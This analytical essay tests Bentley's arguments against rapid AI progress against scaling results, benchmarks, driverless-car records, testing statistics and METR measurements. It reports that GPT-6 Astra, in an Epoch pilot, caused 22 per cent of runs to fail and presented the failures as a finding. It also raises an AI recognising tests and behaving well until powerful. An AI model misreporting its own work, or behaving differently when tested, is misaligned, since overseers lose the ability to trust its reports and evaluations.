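
Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect of scale in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020). When data and training time were plentiful, a model's prediction error fell in proportion to *N*^(−0.076), where *N* is the number of parameters. Each tenfold increase in parameters therefore multiplied the error by about 0.84, a reduction of only about 16 per cent. For a given number of parameters, the network's depth and width made little difference within wide limits.

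Structure still mattered in the same experiments. An older type of network, the LSTM, matched transformers on the first words of a passage but fell behind on later ones because it made poorer use of distant context. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat the company's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, on the same computing budget because it had trained on about four times as much text. Recent gains have also come from more than size. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, OpenAI credits work on reinforcement learning as well as on the initial training. The newsletter Latent Space describes the model as "lightly looped", which suggests that its architecture changed too.

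Bentley may therefore be right that different problems need different structures but wrong about where those structures come from. When researchers train a network on photographs, its early layers develop detectors for edges at various angles, much like cells in an animal's visual cortex, without anyone programming them in. People design a general architecture, and training forms the specialised parts. His worry about breaking old abilities has held up better. Networks that learn a new task often lose the ability to do earlier ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Developers mostly avoid this problem, rather than solve it, by mixing many kinds of data in training.

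### Bentley's list of tasks

In 2018 Bentley proposed a test of the second law. He wrote that no existing AI could use one method to process speech, drive a car, learn a complex video game, run a robot along a busy city street, wash dishes in a sink and plan a company's strategy for generating investment. He specifically included deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks.

"The same method" could mean one learning method or one trained system. If it means one learning method, the claim was already doubtful. In 2015 DeepMind used a single algorithm with the same settings to learn 49 Atari games, though it trained a separate network for each. In 2022 the company's Gato used one network with a single set of parameters to play Atari games, caption images, hold conversations and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It was mediocre at much of this, and reached half of expert performance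 on about 450 of its 604 tasks.

Speech is the easiest item to settle, because Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, released in September 2025, is a single model that takes in text, images, sound and video and answers aloud.

The evidence from driving is mixed. In 2024 Waymo, Google's sister company, trained a version of the general model Gemini to turn camera images into a planned path for a car. The model did well on standard research tests, but it could process only a few images at a time and did not use laser or radar sensors. Waymo's driverless taxis run on a system built for driving, although the company said in December 2025 that it had used Gemini to train one component.

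General models have quickly become good at video games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best ones went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty. That game waits for the player's move, which suits a language model. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of the second law, because it consists of unfamiliar game-like environments that the player has to work out by exploring. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent without anyone designing an algorithm for each environment, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

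Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, builds robot models on top of general models that already handle images and language. In April 2025 one of these robot models tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, and that December a successor scrubbed a greasy frying pan with soap and water. To prepare it for the pan, the company trained the same model on more demonstrations, which is far from inventing a new algorithm.

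Bentley's strongest remaining example is running along a busy street. The humanoid robot Tiangong Ultra finished a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2025 in about 2 hours 40 minutes, but barriers separated it from the human runners, and it followed a man who wore a signalling device. Wheeled delivery robots do cope with crowded pavements, but they move at walking pace and use software made for the purpose.

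No public test matches the investment strategy exactly. The closest is probably APEX-Agents, in which AI agents carry out multi-hour tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the best score in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, at 75.5 per cent. Mercor built the test and supplies experts to AI companies.

The list therefore fails as a claim about learning methods, because large neural networks trained in broadly the same way now handle at least five of the six tasks to some degree. It is still partly right about single trained systems, since the models that drive cars or scrub pans are specialised versions of general ones. But a general model that needs only further training to wash dishes is very different from the separate gears and springs Bentley describes in his essay.

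### What general models still do badly

An AI that can handle many tasks may still not do them well enough to replace a person. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The typical project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, reports a success rate of 16.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5. The highest rate was 2.5 per cent when the index appeared in October 2025. Part of the gain came from adding a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction.

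The research group Epoch AI ran a closer test on its own staff's work. For the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best model averaged 65 per cent, where 100 would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Models did better on well-defined work such as coding than on tasks that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models under test. Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt.

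Newer models did not change the verdict in November, when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 82 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

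*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, has called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". The model's abilities are uneven, but not in the way the second law would predict. If every kind of problem needed its own design, a model should do well where engineers had supplied one and fail elsewhere. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* finds such differences between subjects, but they are small. Astra scores 170 on Epoch's scale for mathematics and 164 for software, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167. The larger failures in Epoch's office occur across subjects and involve poor judgement, especially of the model's own work. Bentley could reply that judgement is one more ability for which nobody has yet found the right structure. That may be so, but it would be a single missing structure,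 and his law requires a new one for every kind of problem.

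## Whether testing keeps progress slow

Suppose engineers do find the right structure for a more intelligent machine. They still have to find out whether it works, and Bentley's third law concerns the cost of doing so. He offers it to people who expect ever faster computers to make AI exponentially more intelligent. His argument in the collection by Bentley and colleagues has five steps:

1. Any small change to the design of an intelligence may destroy some or all of the abilities it already has.
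2. No mathematics can predict what the changed design will be able to do.
3. Engineers must therefore test each new version on every problem it is meant to solve, in all the cases likely to arise during its working life.
4. As an AI learns to handle more, the number of cases can grow exponentially.
5. Testing therefore takes longer and longer, and may in the end limit how intelligent a reliable AI can be.

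Bentley illustrates the fourth step with an AI that sorts objects into two classes by colour alone. If it recognises ten colours, there are ten kinds of object to test. If it also recognises ten shades of each colour, there are 100. With a hundred features of ten values each, there are 10^100. A computer running a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^27. Bentley then asks the reader to imagine that the AI is driving a car and the two classes are road and obstacle.

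The arithmetic is correct, and changes often do break old abilities. Bentley's mistake is in the third step, where he says that "partial testing is not sufficient". Häggström replied that every engineering project relies on partial testing, and asked Bentley to work out how many cases Microsoft would have had to test to avoid relying on it for the latest version of Word. Bentley's own examples involve partial testing too. He says that evolution tested brains in every possible situation, but by his own figures, no number of animals could have met more than a tiny fraction of those situations.

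### How far a sample can go

Testing a sample of cases can be enough because the sample's reliability depends on the number of tests and hardly at all on the number of possible cases. Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of the cases that arise in use, and testers draw *n* of those cases at random. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the system fails in less than about one in a thousand cases. The total number of cases does not appear in the formula, so the result is the same for a million cases or 10^100.

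Programs that read handwritten digits show this in practice. A standard test image has 28 × 28 pixels in 256 shades of grey, which allows about 10^1888 different images. Researchers have long used 10,000 images of real handwritten digits to measure these programs' error rates to within a fraction of a percentage point.

But the same formula is discouraging when failures are rare and serious. About 1.09 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car is no more deadly, its makers would need 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND published this estimate in 2016 and concluded, in an abstract quoted in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". They calculated that a hundred cars driving day and night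 would need about twelve and a half years to cover the distance.

The bound also holds only if the tests resemble the conditions of use. It no longer holds once a car moves to a snowy city or receives new software. Bentley recognizes this and argues that an AI that keeps learning should have to requalify regularly, as pilots do. The bound is useless for a system that behaves differently during tests, as Ofria's digital organisms did.

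### The record of driverless cars

Bentley mentions that Google's cars had driven 2,777,585 km (about 1.7 million miles) autonomously by June 2016 and were still being tested. That distance is less than 1 per cent of what Kalra and Paddock thought necessary. By September 2025 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had logged 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It reported about 90 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. In February 2026 it put its total at nearly 200 million miles.

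These figures are good evidence about serious injuries, which are common enough to measure, but much weaker evidence about deaths, since human drivers would have caused only one or two in 127 million miles. Rare situations also continued to cause problems. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses in Austin. The school district there had reported further violations even after an earlier fix. The next month, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

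Bentley was right that testing would take a long time. Google started its self-driving car project, now Waymo, in 2009, and the public could not hail a car without a safety driver until 2020. But Waymo reached that point through partial testing, using road tests, simulations and a gradual expansion from city to city.

### Trusting a system and improving it

Improving a system takes far fewer tests than establishing that it can be trusted with people's lives. If an old version solves 500 of a thousand problems and a new one solves 600, the developer can be confident that the new one is better, because the standard error of the difference is only about two percentage points. To show that the new version fails less than once in a million uses, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

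METR, a non-profit organisation that measures AI abilities, has encountered this difference in its own work. It estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an accurate figure for 99 per cent success would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Developers have kept building more capable models without that figure.

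A lack of trust slows the use of AI, and lost sales could leave less money for research. But a company can use an unproven model in its own research, where most mistakes waste time and computing power rather than endanger lives. Testing directly limits capability only when developers need it to find out what works. Some of these tests are slow, since developers may be able to judge a new training method only after a run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks. This is a better argument for slow progress than Bentley's, which depends on testing 10^100 cases.

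Bostrom and Yudkowsky agree that nobody could test a superintelligence thoroughly, which is one reason they are alarmed. Bentley quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, who found it hard to see why anyone would install such systems widely without extensive testing. Minsky's point is reassuring only if developers wait for the results and the tests reveal the danger. A company racing its competitors may not wait, and an AI that recognises a test could behave well until it was powerful enough not to need to.

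Engineers have usually been able to learn from accidents. After people died in car crashes, manufacturers added seat belts and airbags. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Häggström quoted in January 2018, objected, "When the end of the world is at stake, that is a terrible strategy." Bostrom had made the same point earlier. Even if Bentley's law is true, it limits only how intelligent a *reliable* AI can become and does not prevent someone from building an unreliable superintelligence.

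### Bostrom's growth formula

Whether self-improving AI would take off depends on how fast further improvements get harder. Bostrom expressed this in a formula that the philosopher David Thorstad examines in detail (Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is one of the theory's most thorough critics):

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*.

Here *I* is intelligence, *O* is optimisation power (the amount of design effort weighted by its quality), and *R* is recalcitrance (the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence). The constants *a*, *b*, *c* and *r* are positive. Once AI does most of the design work, *O* may be proportional to *I*, so that *O* = *cI*. In that case, the outcome depends on how *R* varies.

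| Recalcitrance | Growth equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as intelligence rises: *R* = *b*/*I* | d*I*/d*t* = (*c*/*b*)*I*² | Hyperbolic growth, which becomes infinite in a finite time |
| Constant: *R* = *r* | d*I*/d*t* = (*c*/*r*)*I* | Exponential growth |
| Rises in proportion: *R* = *rI* | d*I*/d*t* = *c*/*r* | Growth in a straight line |
| Rises exponentially: *R* = *r*e^(*aI*) | d*I*/d*t* = (*c*/*r*)*I*e^(−*aI*) | Roughly logarithmic growth |

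If testing made every step take exponentially longer, intelligence would grow logarithmically under Bentley's law. Each tenfold increase in the time elapsed would add only about the same amount of intelligence. Bentley's comparison with the speed of light suggests a stricter limit, because nothing can exceed that speed, whereas logarithmic growth has no ceiling. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh expects superhuman AI but doubts that it will run away. He gives an example of growth with a ceiling, in which each generation of AI gains only half as much as the one before. Such an AI could improve itself forever without ever more than doubling its intelligence.

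Walsh also points out that the shape of the curve depends on the scale. Exponential growth becomes a straight line if one measures intelligence by its logarithm. This affects Thorstad's evidence that exponentially more computing power has brought only linear gains in computer chess. Those gains are in Elo ratings, which are already logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so the same programs improved exponentially when measured by odds.

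Thorstad's case rests on three points besides chess. First, good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Second, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the whole process gets only ten times faster. Third, rapid growth often levels off. In a well-known 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth, the population reached infinity in 2026.

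He also found a weakness in Bostrom's argument for falling recalcitrance. Bostrom supposed that AI systems might double in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and better software. But chipmakers needed eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971 to keep up with Moore's law.

However, that example can also be used against Thorstad. An eighteenfold increase is just over four doublings of effort. Over the same 43 years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, at one doubling every two years, or about five times for each doubling of effort. If the chips had been doing the research, and their output had risen in proportion to their capacity, progress would have accelerated even though each step was harder than the last. Diminishing returns therefore do not rule out an explosion. But research ability does not rise in proportion to chip density,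 and Thorstad's strongest point is that intelligence has grown much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

More direct evidence comes from AI research itself. METR studied how much AI is speeding up work at Anthropic, a leading AI company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

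Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, took the findings as a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that a doubling in speed rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. He calls an explosion "far from inevitable".

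### Hard work, hype and forecasts

Bentley also writes that thousands of engineers labour over each small gain, while grand predictions do damage. He argues that excitement attracts investment and new regulation, but then the technology disappoints, investors withdraw, and the rules stifle the remaining work. Researchers call the result an AI winter. He cites Claude Shannon's failed forecast of 1961 as an example of such excitement. But an AI winter shows that investors lost patience, which is poor evidence about what is possible. Neural networks went out of fashion more than once before they became the basis of modern AI.

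Hard work also does not show that a breakthrough is far off, as Yudkowsky argued in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He described a conference where leading researchers had said that progress would not be very fast, and where he asked them for the *least* impressive achievement they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, much more tentatively than before. One predicted that programs would not get 80 or 90 per cent right on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. That forecast held for two years, but models passed 90 per cent in 2019.

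Häggström observed that Bentley, despite distrusting forecasts, was the only one of the report's four contributors who claimed he could predict the future.

He also accused Bentley of quoting a survey in a "shamelessly misleading fashion". The survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues (2017), had answers from 352 machine-learning researchers. Bentley correctly reports that they gave a 50 per cent chance of AI outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years, and notes that opinions varied widely, but he dismisses the forecast as likely to be no more accurate than Shannon's. He omits the 10 per cent chance they gave to the same event within nine years, and their median estimate of a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. A reader would not learn from the figure he quotes that many of the experts he claims to speak for took the danger seriously.

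Some of the survey's forecasts were too late, the opposite of Shannon's error. The researchers expected AI to write high-school essays by about 2026, but ChatGPT was writing them in 2022. When Grace's group repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, the date by which they gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming humans at every task had moved to 2047.

### METR's measurements

METR has tried to replace such opinions with a measured trend. Its researchers Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on mostly software tasks, then found the task length at which each AI model succeeded half the time. This "time horizon" was about 50 minutes for the best models and had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter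 for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially on a task set that now included much longer tasks.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The individual figures are least certain for the strongest models, because few existing tasks are hard enough for them. Early in 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated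 AI capabilities (again)*.

Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and concludes that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI's and Google's staff use AI. At 80 per cent success, the estimated task lengths were 33 and 41 times as long as those the companies had recorded.

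The speed-up may be narrower than the trend suggests. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found a clear acceleration around 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length, but warned that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR's November report included some of these tasks. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at one of them, scoring philosophical arguments.

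Testing has become harder, as Bentley said it would, while measured progress has sped up. His law fits one of METR's results better. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.
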